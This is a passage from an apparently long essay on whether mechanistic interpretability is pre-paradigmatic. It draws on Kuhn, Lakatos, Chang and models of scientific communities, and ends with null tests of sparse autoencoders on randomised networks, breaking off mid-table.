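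| Crisis | A paradigm whose rules have blurred | Expected, because repairs and rival proposals multiply |
| Shift | Growing agreement on a successor | One large replacement, after which change slows |

Methods change often both before a field has its first paradigm and during a crisis, so the pace of change can't show which of the two a field is in. Kuhn notes that research looks much the same in both, except that in a crisis scientists disagree about less and can say more exactly what they disagree about.

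Calling interpretability "pre-paradigmatic" doesn't settle which reading of turnover is right. The term implies that the field lacks foundations, as the missing-foundations view holds. But Kuhn credits the rival schools of early optics with many of the concepts and techniques that Newton later used, so a field without a paradigm can still make progress, as the exploration view holds.

### Exploring before measuring

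In *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay, Olah and his colleagues found Kuhn's description of pre-paradigmatic fields "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability, because researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it, or how to judge the results. They did not think this was a good state for a field, since researchers struggle to be productive in it.

Their remedy was to study circuits, small groups of features and the weights that connect them. Claims about something so small can be refuted, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights are edited. They hoped that circuits might become an "epistemic foundation" for the field, with claims about a whole model broken down into claims about its circuits. So the researchers now most associated with the case for exploration were looking for foundations. Polysemantic neurons were an obstacle, because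 if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

Four years later Olah and Jermyn still thought the basic abstractions were open to debate, including whether to think of models in terms of features at all. They distrust fixed metrics at this stage because a single number hides most of what it summarises. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different when plotted. They object in particular to papers that define a metric, assert that it tracks some interesting property, and then measure it with great care. The assertion is the doubtful step, and careful measurement doesn't test it. For instance, a researcher can count an SAE's active entries exactly without learning whether any of them means anything.

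They think metrics are popular partly for social reasons. Standard plots need a single number from each experiment, and a scientist who presents results in a standard format will at least be seen as doing science. They want researchers to look first and measure later, as biologists discovered cells long before doctors counted white blood cells. They expect good metrics to come from close observation and think new ones deserve suspicion.

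Potts is sympathetic to this argument but wary of it. He began his career in linguistics, which he says is still exploratory in this way. Noam Chomsky published *The Minimalist Program* in 1995 and has always presented it as a programme rather than a theory. Linguists have studied it intensively ever since, and they joke that it still hasn't become a theory.

Potts also argues that a field without benchmarks is harder for newcomers to enter. If an unfamiliar method does well on an accepted benchmark, people will probably listen to its inventor. Without benchmarks, prominent groups get attention whatever they do, and everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. He admits to some sour grapes, since he thinks people listen to Anthropic's ideas automatically, while his own group usually needs a good score to get attention.

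Finally, he thinks the field can have benchmarks and keep its freedom. He accepts that a benchmark can tempt people to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones. But his group built AxBench, the steering benchmark on which SAEs did badly, in a few months on a small budget. He estimates that Anthropic could produce a new variant every week, in response to new ideas and problems, and hardly notice the cost.

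The linguistics example is weak evidence, because nobody knows how linguistics would have developed with benchmarks. The proposal for disposable benchmarks is stronger and answers much of what Olah and Jermyn say. They object to relying on a number before anyone knows what it measures, and researchers need to rely much less on a test they expect to discard.

But replacing a benchmark only removes the faults people have noticed. AxBench scores steering, which can succeed for the wrong reason, as it did in Marks and Tegmark's experiment. Even if researchers introduced a new steering benchmark every week, each one could have the same fault. Disposable benchmarks would do more to reduce unequal attention, since even an imperfect shared test lets an unknown group produce a result that a famous group has to answer.

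### An inherited paradigm and its two waves

Lee Sharkey, a leading developer of parameter decomposition, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm. By a paradigm he means a set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. He thinks the field inherited nearly all of these from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of explaining thought with networks of simple units.

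| In interpretability | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|
| Collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most | Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 work on what single neurons do |
| Switching off part of a network | Burning or cooling part of a brain |
| Features added together as overlapping directions | Smolensky's work of 1990 |
| Polysemantic neurons | "Mixed selectivity" in brains, observed perhaps as early as 1998 |
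| Sparse autoencoders | Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, 1996 |
| The "Donald Trump" neuron in an image model, 2021 | The "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in human brains, 2005 |

The last row is about standards. In both fields, showing that a particular neuron takes part in some interesting representation counts as a result. Sharkey is unhappy with this inheritance because computational neuroscience has made limited progress, but he points out that being unhappy with a paradigm doesn't mean it is absent.

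Sharkey sees smaller paradigms, which he calls waves, within the inherited one. One wave, from about 2012 to 2021, centred on neurons and ended in a crisis over polysemanticity, the fact that neurons respond to mixtures of things. Sharkey finds that crisis curious because neuroscientists already knew this, but interpretability researchers had failed to import that part of the paradigm.

The next wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition* and centred on sparse dictionaries. In Sharkey's view this brought the field up to date with its parent discipline, which had used both the idea and the method since the 1990s. The dictionaries produced anomalies of their own:

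- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey suspects that many of the other problems follow from this one.
- Some features seem to need several dimensions, and there is no general way to tell where such a feature begins and ends.
- Features sit in particular arrangements relative to one another, and the theory does not explain why.
- Larger dictionaries split and absorb features.
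- Researchers have proposed ways to handle representations spread over several layers or attention heads, but the proposals are inconsistent with one another or leave the other anomalies untouched.
- Attempts to use dictionary entries for practical tasks have had mixed results.

By 2025 people were openly questioning the assumptions behind the dictionaries, which Sharkey takes as the sign of a crisis. He adds that a crisis doesn't require everyone to be discontented, and that good work within the wave continued. He says parameter decomposition could lead to a third wave but has not yet done so.

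This account explains turnover better than the word "pre-paradigmatic" does, because it predicts a long period of work on one unit of analysis, then a growing list of specific failures, then a search for another unit. The record since 2013 roughly fits this pattern. Kuhn's theory allows for changes on this small scale, since he thought a revolution could be visible only to the specialists whose work it upset. The discovery of X-rays, for example, was revolutionary for physicists who worked on radiation, but astronomers could simply add it to what they already knew.

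Sharkey concedes that whether interpretability has a paradigm depends on which field it belongs to, a choice he calls subjective. He says it has a paradigm as a branch of computational neuroscience but could "very validly" count as pre-paradigmatic if it is a branch of machine learning. His reason is that interpretability researchers have had to fight for recognition and are still trying to establish facts, concepts and practices that the machine learning community accepts.

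### Whether an inherited paradigm is enough

Kuhn's description of early science weakens the argument from inheritance even if every row of Sharkey's table is right. Collecting facts requires some beliefs about which ones matter, and *The Route to Normal Science* says a young field often takes those beliefs from outside, sometimes from another science. The early electricians all borrowed from the same mechanical philosophy, and most read one another's work. Kuhn still counts them as pre-paradigmatic because they had no achievement that ended their arguments over fundamentals. Interpretability researchers may likewise have borrowed from neuroscience without gaining a paradigm.

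A commenter on Sharkey's post who was trained in neuroscience doubted that interpretability had borrowed so much from that field. Researchers in almost every science learn what a part does by increasing or reducing it, so switching off neurons is weak evidence that the method came from neuroscience. Many of the shared ideas also date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience and artificial neural network research were less separate than they are now. The commenter found other parallels more convincing, such as compressing activations to a few dimensions to look for cycles in them.

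Adam Shai, who also replied, agreed that interpretability had inherited its framework from neuroscience but thought this was bad news. Sharkey had attributed neuroscience's slow progress to the difficulty of doing computational science on brains, whereas Shai suspected that the framework itself was wrong. Language models have given researchers an intelligent system that is easy to experiment on, and Shai took the limited progress since then as weak evidence against Sharkey's explanation. Sharkey replied that he probably thought current ideas were closer to correct than Shai did, and that he saw no reason why the right framework should be far from existing ideas.

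Shai then questioned whether parameter decomposition would be a new paradigm. He rewrote much of Sharkey's case for it as a case for "activation decomposition", which is roughly what SAE researchers already do, and showed that it still read well. Sharkey answered that he had not called it a new paradigm, and that a method designed to solve the dictionaries' anomalies would naturally resemble them. If Shai is right, the move from activations to weights counts as less turnover than the change of unit suggests, because more of the earlier thinking carries over.

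Shai's last question was whether calling the field "pre-paradigmatic" should affect what anyone does. He guessed that most people who use the term only mean that the field currently has no good paradigm. Sharkey wasn't sure the label had practical consequences either.

A commenter called TsviBT wanted a word for fields that have no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, because such fields share features that should affect how people do research and recruit researchers. The 2024 post *mech interp lacks good paradigms* already described interpretability that way in its title, its author replied. The two did not disagree about the state of the field, but TsviBT answered that people coordinate better around a single word.

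The 2024 post draws on Kuhn to support that shared judgement with three criteria for a paradigm. There should be good reason to believe it, it should apply widely, and others should be able to build on it. Three candidate paradigms meet these criteria to different degrees.

The strongest candidate is a 2021 mathematical description of how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, breaks down into simpler, nearly linear parts. The post gives it 4.5 out of 5 for credibility and full marks on the other two criteria. Its weakness is that it works at too low a level, much as a complete account of an animal's chemistry would be true and general but wouldn't tell us whether the animal had goals.

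The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent features as directions, scores only 2 out of 5 for both generality and usefulness to later work. If researchers look for a concept's direction and fail to find it, they can blame the dataset or the model, decide that the model stores this concept in some other way, or say that the concept was never one of the model's real features. It is hard to make predictions with the hypothesis when researchers can explain away a failure in so many ways.

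Superposition is in between, with 3 for credibility, 4 for generality and 5 for usefulness. The post's author believes it but thinks the evidence leaves other explanations open. One is that SAEs work by sorting activations into clusters. If animals differed only in leg length and tail length, and only three combinations existed, an SAE would probably learn one entry for each kind of animal. People would find all three entries easy to interpret, but the SAE would have missed the two variables that generate the data.

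Philosophers have also tried to supply the missing standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the search for explanations of a model that are causal, falsifiable and about what happens inside it. Their standard is stricter than matching the model's outputs. An explanation is faithful, over a given set of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values s₁, s₂, s₃ … closely match the model's activations x₁, x₂, x₃ … at each layer. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that looks up the answer in a table would predict each other's answers perfectly, but neither would explain how the other works.

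Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. Their definition could give researchers a common standard, but on Kuhn's account, fields seldom unite around definitions. In a 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn wrote that the word "paradigm" best fits the solved problems that students imitate, such as the inclined plane in physics. Interpretability has some candidates, including the circuits that detect curves in image models, though none has ended the arguments over what to study.

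### Kuhn's test and the retreat from SAEs

We can at least use Kuhn's scheme to examine a particular replacement. He argues that scientists drop a failing paradigm only when they accept another, after comparing both with nature and with each other. In the 2025 retreat from SAEs, by contrast, many researchers lost confidence in the method before they agreed on a successor.

According to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, crises end in one of three ways. The old approach may solve the problem after all, scientists may leave it to a later generation with better tools, or a new candidate paradigm may appear and scientists fight over whether to accept it. Since 2025, different groups have acted as if each had happened. Some kept improving sparse dictionaries and built attribution graphs on them. Others gave up on full understanding for the time being and turned to more immediately useful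 work. Still others moved to parameter decomposition.

This could mean either that the crisis is still going on or that SAEs were popular without ever being a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. It is unclear from the evidence which is right. Sharkey's list of anomalies is specific, as one would expect in a crisis, but its first item is the definition of a feature, and researchers who can't define their basic object look more like Kuhn's early electricians.

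The postscript is more useful for judging whether the field behaved well. In it, Kuhn argues that science benefits when its members disagree about how serious an anomaly is, because disagreement spreads the risk. If everyone treated each anomaly as a crisis, science would stop, and if no one ever did, there would be few or no revolutions. By this standard, the field has been in better shape since enthusiasm for SAEs peaked, because several groups are betting on different outcomes. Potts had similarly wanted a diversified portfolio of methods across the field. So a period with more competing methods may be healthier than one in which nearly everyone agrees.

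### Lakatos's test and the move from neurons to SAEs

Kuhn describes how scientists change their minds but offers no simple rule for whether they were right to. The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted such a rule. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he judges a series of theories together as a programme. Researchers refuse to give up the assumptions in the programme's hard core, and when something goes wrong they adjust the assumptions in a protective belt around it. An adjustment is theoretically progressive if it predicts some new and unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if at least some of those predictions turn out to be correct. Lakatos calls a programme degenerating if it only patches old failures.

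When researchers moved from neurons to SAEs, they kept the hard core, the idea that networks represent features and connect them through weights. The protective belt had included the assumption that each feature has its own neuron, which researchers replaced with superposition after polysemantic neurons showed it was wrong. This could have been just an ad hoc fix, because any neuron with several meanings can be explained after the fact by saying that features overlap.

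But superposition also led to new predictions. *Zoom In* describes an image classifier with a neuron for cars in one layer. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The essay suggests that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. If so, networks should pack more features into a layer when those features rarely occur together, and a suitable method should be able to separate them again.

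Elhage and colleagues found the expected packing in very small networks, and Bricken and colleagues later extracted far more features than neurons from a language model. The number of features is weak evidence because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and the clustering explanation could explain some of the human rater's preference for those features. Still, the replacement led researchers to look for something they had not yet observed, and they found at least part of it. By Lakatos's test, the replacement was progressive, though the confirmation is much firmer for small networks than for large ones.

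Many of the later changes to SAEs do less well. The usual sparsity penalty pulls the strengths of active entries towards zero, which makes the reconstruction too weak. Researchers proposed several remedies for this side effect, called shrinkage. Gated SAEs decide separately whether an entry is active and how strong it is, TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest entries, and JumpReLU SAEs set to zero any entry below a learned threshold. A critic could call these changes degeneration, because they all repair the tool and none predicts anything new about the networks under study.

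Applying Lakatos's test strictly to interpretability would be too harsh for two reasons. Lakatos urged leniency towards young research programmes but didn't say how long it should last, so his test works better on past research than on methods introduced last year. He also designed the test for theories, and an instrument can improve without predicting anything, as the history of the thermometer shows.

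### Chang's thermometers and the move to natural language autoencoders

The philosopher Hasok Chang tells that history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The people who built early thermometers faced a circular problem. To trust a mercury thermometer, they had to know that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, but to check this they already had to know the temperature. They had no accepted theory of heat to help them.

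They improved their instruments anyway. At first they had only the sensation of hot and cold, which was enough to show that a column of liquid usually rises when things feel warmer. They could then use the column to correct their senses, for example when the same water felt warm to one hand and cool to the other. Next they looked for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. The temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel, so they learned to put the thermometer in the steam instead.

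In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without assuming any theory of heat, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when they held air of different densities. A type that fails this test can't be right, although one that passes may still be wrong. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature theoretically only afterwards. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage relies on an imperfect earlier standard and then corrects it.

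Researchers who replaced dictionary entries with NLA texts face the same circularity, because nobody knows independently what an activation encodes. Their nearest equivalent to a fixed point is a model in which somebody has planted a behaviour and therefore knows its cause. NLAs have already helped auditors with one such model, and their results on rhyme planning agreed with those from an older instrument, attribution graphs. By Chang's standard this is an improvement, even though no one has a theory of what NLAs measure.

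It is still a small improvement. One planted behaviour tests an NLA against only one known answer, and an NLA whose output includes an invented king may also be wrong where nobody knows the answer. The natural next step would be Regnault's test, which here means training several NLAs separately on the same model and comparing their claims about the same activation. Agreement wouldn't prove the claims true, since the NLAs could share a bias, but disagreement would show that at least some claims were false or incomplete.

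Chang's account therefore counts against the strong claim that interpretability must settle its foundations before its methods can improve. It also suggests that exploration leads to progress only if researchers have ways to check new methods. Thermometry advanced because its practitioners had fixed points and kept checking their instruments against one another, and new thermometers alone would not have improved measurement.

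## When trying many methods selects better ones: formal models

Researchers in several fields have built simplified mathematical models of communities that try out methods. These models help show when trying more methods leads to better ones.

### Exploration and exploitation

An organisation can explore, by trying new possibilities, or exploit, by refining what it already does. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, argued that an organisation that only explores ends up with many undeveloped ideas and little skill at any of them, while one that only exploits gets stuck with something second-rate. Organisations tend to drift towards exploitation because it brings results soon and predictably, whereas March describes the returns to exploration as "uncertain, distant, and often negative". Practice adds to this drift, because a group that has used a poor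 method for years may get better results from it than from a superior method it has barely tried, and so sees no reason to switch.

March used a small simulation to study how this affects knowledge. It has 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs about these facts, and their organisation has an official view, which starts blank. In each period, people may adopt parts of the official view that differ from their own beliefs, and the official view may move towards the majority opinion of the people who are right about more facts than it is. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, some of which may be false. These shared beliefs are more accurate if people adopt the official view slowly, because it can improve only while some people disagree with it.

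March also let members leave and replaced them with newcomers whose beliefs were random. If members conformed quickly, a moderate amount of replacement improved the official view. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some happened to be right where everyone else was wrong. If members conformed slowly, they already disagreed a lot, and replacing people made the official view worse.

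March modeled turnover of people, so the result applies to methods only by analogy. The analogy suggests that new approaches help most in a field where everyone quickly adopts the prevailing one, as Potts says happened with SAEs. But March's simulation makes learning easier than it is in practice, because the organization updates its official view only from people who really are better informed, and the model does not explain how anyone could identify them.

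### Scientists choosing between two methods

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled communities in which each scientist works on whichever method currently looks better. A method that nobody uses produces no new evidence, so a few unlucky results can end work on a good method permanently.

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* describes four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two try it. Both get mildly discouraging results, each with a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four researchers share these results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now think the new treatment is probably worse, so nobody tests it again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her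 own result, she would still have put the probability at 0.56 and kept testing the treatment. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, which is not especially low.

The general model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, has two methods. Method A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Method B succeeds with probability 0.5 + f, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 0.5 + f or 0.5 − f. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief p that B is the better method. In every round, those with p above 0.5 try B n times, and the others use A. They then update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. For a batch of n trials of B with s successes, the rule works out as

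new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + f) / (0.5 − f))²ˢ⁻ⁿ

where the odds are p / (1 − p). Each success multiplies the odds by the same factor, and each failure divides them by it. Trials of A leave the odds unchanged, because its success rate is no guide to B's. A run ends when everyone has given up on B or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

Zollman ran this model 10,000 times for each of several networks, including a cycle, where each scientist sees the results of two neighbours, and a complete network, where everyone sees all the results. Scientists in the cycle settled on the better method more often than those in the complete network, but took much longer. He then tried every possible network of up to six scientists and found that those with fewer connections were generally slower but more reliable. In a sparse network, an unlucky batch of results discourages only the few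 scientists who see it, and others keep testing B long enough for better results to come in.

Zollman later named the underlying benefit transient diversity, meaning that scientists work on different methods for a while before they agree. Stubborn initial beliefs can also produce it. But when he modeled scientists with both stubborn beliefs and few connections, many groups failed to agree. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to other kinds of teamwork, arguing that many arrangements that help groups, including individual inertia and noisy communication, work by widening the search or slowing the spread of solutions.

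### How hard the choice has to be

Zollman's simulations used two methods with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. In batches of 1,000 trials, the better method fails more often than it succeeds in about 46% of batches, so its users get discouraging results almost as often as encouraging ones. That share drops to about 25% if the better method succeeds 51% of the time, and to about 5% if it succeeds 52.5% of the time.

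The advantage of sparse networks should therefore shrink quickly as the methods become easier to tell apart, and *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that it does. With ten scientists, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. Larger communities also gained less from sparse networks. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle found it in every run but took 1,977.

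So limiting communication helps only when learning is hard, which can happen when the methods are similar, there are few researchers, or the batches of data are small. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that withholding data is an odd way to address a shortage of it. They prefer to have some researchers persist with the less popular method, or to require more evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. They are much more confident that transient diversity itself is valuable, since it helped in all the models they discuss.

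Zollman (2025) reviews the later research in *Beliefs and Social Networks* and reaches a similar conclusion. Diversity helps with hard problems and makes little difference to easy ones. This also holds in models where researchers search among hundreds or thousands of related options, and several laboratory experiments with human groups have found that limiting information can improve their solutions. He adds that exploration is a public good, because the person who tries an unpromising option risks a poor result while everyone learns from it. Individuals left to themselves may therefore explore too little.

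In these models, a community benefits when its researchers work on different methods at the same time, which is a narrower claim than the exploration view needs. If everyone in a field moves together from one method to the next, the field has high turnover but little diversity, and in Zollman's model this is how a community loses a good method. High turnover is therefore weak evidence of healthy exploration unless some researchers keep working on the alternatives.

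### Labs copied for their output

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled a community in which methods spread because the labs that use them publish a lot. Their simulation has 100 labs and repeats four steps:

1. Each lab may start a study. Labs that put more effort into rigour take longer, so the chance of starting one is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, where e is effort on a scale from 1 to 100.
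2. The lab tests a hypothesis. A new hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, the test is positive with probability W, the lab's power. If it is false, the test is still positive with probability W / (1 + (1 − W)e), which falls as effort rises.
3. Journals publish all positive results about new hypotheses and no negative ones, and labs earn credit for each publication.
4. The oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes. The lab with the most credit in another random ten founds a new one, which copies its methods with occasional small random changes.

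The labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. None of them cheats or even tries to publish more. When Smaldino and McElreath kept power fixed and let effort change, effort nevertheless fell steadily over a million rounds, and the share of published findings that were false rose. Their equations show how strong the pressure is if we compare a lab at the starting level of effort with one at the minimum, leaving out replications:

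| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in a round | 62.5% | 100% |
| False hypotheses that test positive | 5% | 67% |
| True findings published per 100 rounds | 5 | 8 |
| False findings published per 100 rounds | 2.8 | 60 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as much, so other labs copy it. It even makes more true discoveries, but readers can't tell which of its findings are true.

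Smaldino and McElreath then added replication on very favourable terms. Labs could always publish replications, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned from that finding. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, only more slowly. Careful labs could do better on average under these rules, but new labs copied the top performers, which were careless labs that had not been caught. March had found something similar in a model of competition for first place. As the number of competitors grows, variable results help more and a good average helps less.

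Smaldino and McElreath expect their result to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if less effort lets a lab produce more, though they did not test the full range of settings. They also offer some evidence from 44 reviews of social and behavioural science covering 1960 to 2011, in which studies had on average only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. This figure did not improve over time, despite repeated advice to run larger studies.

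### What the best score is worth

Zollman's scientists and Smaldino and McElreath's labs both favour whatever scores best, but the scores measure different things. In Zollman's model, a method's score is its true success rate plus luck, so more data bring the score closer to the true rate. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the score is a lab's output, which increases when the lab is less rigorous.

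We can illustrate the difference with a simple calculation. Suppose that every method has a true quality and a test score, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. Here r represents test validity, or how closely the score tracks the quality that the test is meant to measure. A method that scores s then has an expected quality of r × s. If a field tries n methods and keeps the one with the highest score, then

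expected true quality of the winner = r × Mₙ

where Mₙ is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum is about 0.85 for three draws and 2.51 for 100.

| Methods tried | Expected quality if r = 0.2 | Expected quality if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 2.59 |

In this illustration, a field that tries 100 methods with a poor test gains about 0.50 standard deviations, less than the 0.68 it would gain from three methods and a good test. Even 1,000 methods with the poor test would gain less than 0.68. Doubling the number of methods from 100 to 200 would add only about 0.05, whereas doubling the test's validity from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the gain.

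Turnover improves tools only to the extent that the test is valid, and the scores don't show whether it is. The best of 100 methods scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average whether the test is good or bad. If r, the correlation between test scores and real quality, is zero, replacing methods improves nothing, however many candidates there are. If r is negative, as it is between output and rigour in Smaldino and McElreath's model, trying more methods makes the winner worse.

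The reason for a test's low validity also matters. When r is 0.2, the errors in the scores have 24 times the variance of true quality. Averaging 100 independent repetitions of the test raises r to about 0.90 if those errors are random, but doesn't help if the test consistently rewards the wrong thing.

Research on stomach ulcers shows how this can happen. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and convinced most researchers to give up on a bacterial cause. Philosophers cite the case as an example of a community that converged too early. But Palmer had used a stain that does not show the responsible bacterium well, so another 1,000 biopsies prepared the same way would probably have been just as misleading. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979 using a different stain. Here it was important to vary the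 test as well as the theory.

### Which assumptions fit interpretability

Some of Zollman's assumptions fit interpretability well. Researchers learn about a method mainly by working on it, so an abandoned method produces little new evidence. Differences between methods can also be small compared with the noise, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' blind comparison of transcoder and SAE features. Under Zollman's models, a field facing such a hard choice should keep several methods going, so the convergence on SAEs may have harmed interpretability by reducing the diversity of methods.

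In other respects the danger is probably smaller than Zollman's model implies. The two methods in his model never change, while interpretability methods improve as people work on them, and later methods reuse parts of earlier ones. Researchers who moved from SAEs to transcoders, for example, kept some of what they had learned. The models with many related options fit this situation better.

Smaldino and McElreath's model only partly fits interpretability. Interpretability researchers publish negative results, such as Google DeepMind's on SAEs, and they give technical reasons for dropping a method, whereas the labs in the model simply copy whoever has the most credit. But one of the two conditions Smaldino and McElreath name is that less effort yields more output, and a striking demonstration surely takes less time than a careful comparison with simple alternatives. If Potts is right that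 the Golden Gate demonstration won people over without such a comparison, the pressure in the model exists in interpretability too.

The models assume that researchers can recognise success, and this is the assumption that fits interpretability worst. The scientists in Zollman's model learn from payoffs, which he thought was of little concern because payoffs can stand for experimental results in general. This is reasonable for a medical treatment, since doctors can usually see whether patients recover. In interpretability, the payoff is often a reconstruction error, a human rating or the effect of steering, and any of these can reward the wrong thing, as steering did in Marks and Tegmark's experiment. Scientists who updated perfectly on such scores would still converge on the method that scored best, whether or not it was the best method, and more data would make them more confident in it.

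Researchers could estimate r by testing many methods on cases with known answers, such as models with planted behaviours, and checking how well the usual scores predict which methods find those answers. The estimate would apply only to similar cases, because a test that works well for planted behaviours may work less well for behaviours a model learned in ordinary training.

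## Controlled checks on random networks and repeated runs

The easiest test case with a known answer is an untrained network, which has learned nothing because its weights are still random numbers. Running a method on such a network is called a null test. If the results look as good as they do on a trained network, they are no evidence of anything learned. Failing this test is more serious than misreading a single feature, because a high score then gives no reason to trust any of the features behind it, and later researchers have nothing to build on.

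The other check is to repeat a run on the same trained network and see how much of the result changes.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional scenes. The analysis had tested each small volume of the scan separately, without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests will produce about 500 false alarms even when there is no brain activity to find.

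*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In an early example from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of networks and found that saliency maps could still look plausible. Anyone judging those maps by eye would have accepted an explanation of a network whose training had been erased.

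Allowing for the number of tests is enough to deal with the salmon, but not with probes. A probe on a random network often does beat guessing, because information about which words are in a sentence survives a pass through random layers. The position paper therefore compares each trained network with many randomised copies:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of randomised networks, and k is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one. With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

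The researchers tried this on BERT, an older language model, with probes that predicted whether a film review was positive. At every layer, these probes clearly beat guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

In Pythia-160M, a small open model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variation in location using the embeddings alone. With random layers on top of the embeddings, they explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the trained layers do add some information about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

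### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the test on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model in which they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance
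- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding, so that a word never looked the same twice

For 100 entries from each SAE, another language model read the passages that most activated the entry and wrote an explanation of it. It then saw passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the right tokens were marked. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures showed a similar pattern.

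In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably worse than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated trained from random networks in a one-layer model. The scores therefore distinguished trained from random networks in the kind of small model that made SAEs popular, but not in models closer in size to those people wanted to explain.

The control is important for judging how bad this failure is. A dead salmon has no thoughts to find, but an untrained network that reads English still contains English. Suppose that each embedding x is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where z lists the features' strengths and the columns of D are their directions. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

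Wx = (WD)z

which is a sum of the same few features along new directions. An SAE could find them there without having gone wrong. Heap and colleagues showed with toy data that random networks may even make such structure sparser, but they left open which effect explains their results. When they removed the structure by feeding in noise, the SAEs' scores fell to near chance, as they should.

The objection that random networks have real structure is correct, so the SAEs were finding real patterns. The failure was that people wanted SAEs to show what a model had learned in training, and the scores could not distinguish that from what was already in the text.

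Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from randomised ones by measuring how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models it stayed low, because most entries responded to only one token or a few. An entry that responds only to the word "the" is very easy to explain, which may be why the explanation scores were so high. The paper was previously titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The evidence better supports its current title, which attributes the result to the metrics.

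### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A null test can randomise the method instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on ordinary trained models but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the directions that determine when each entry becomes active. In a milder version, the dictionary's directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

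| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

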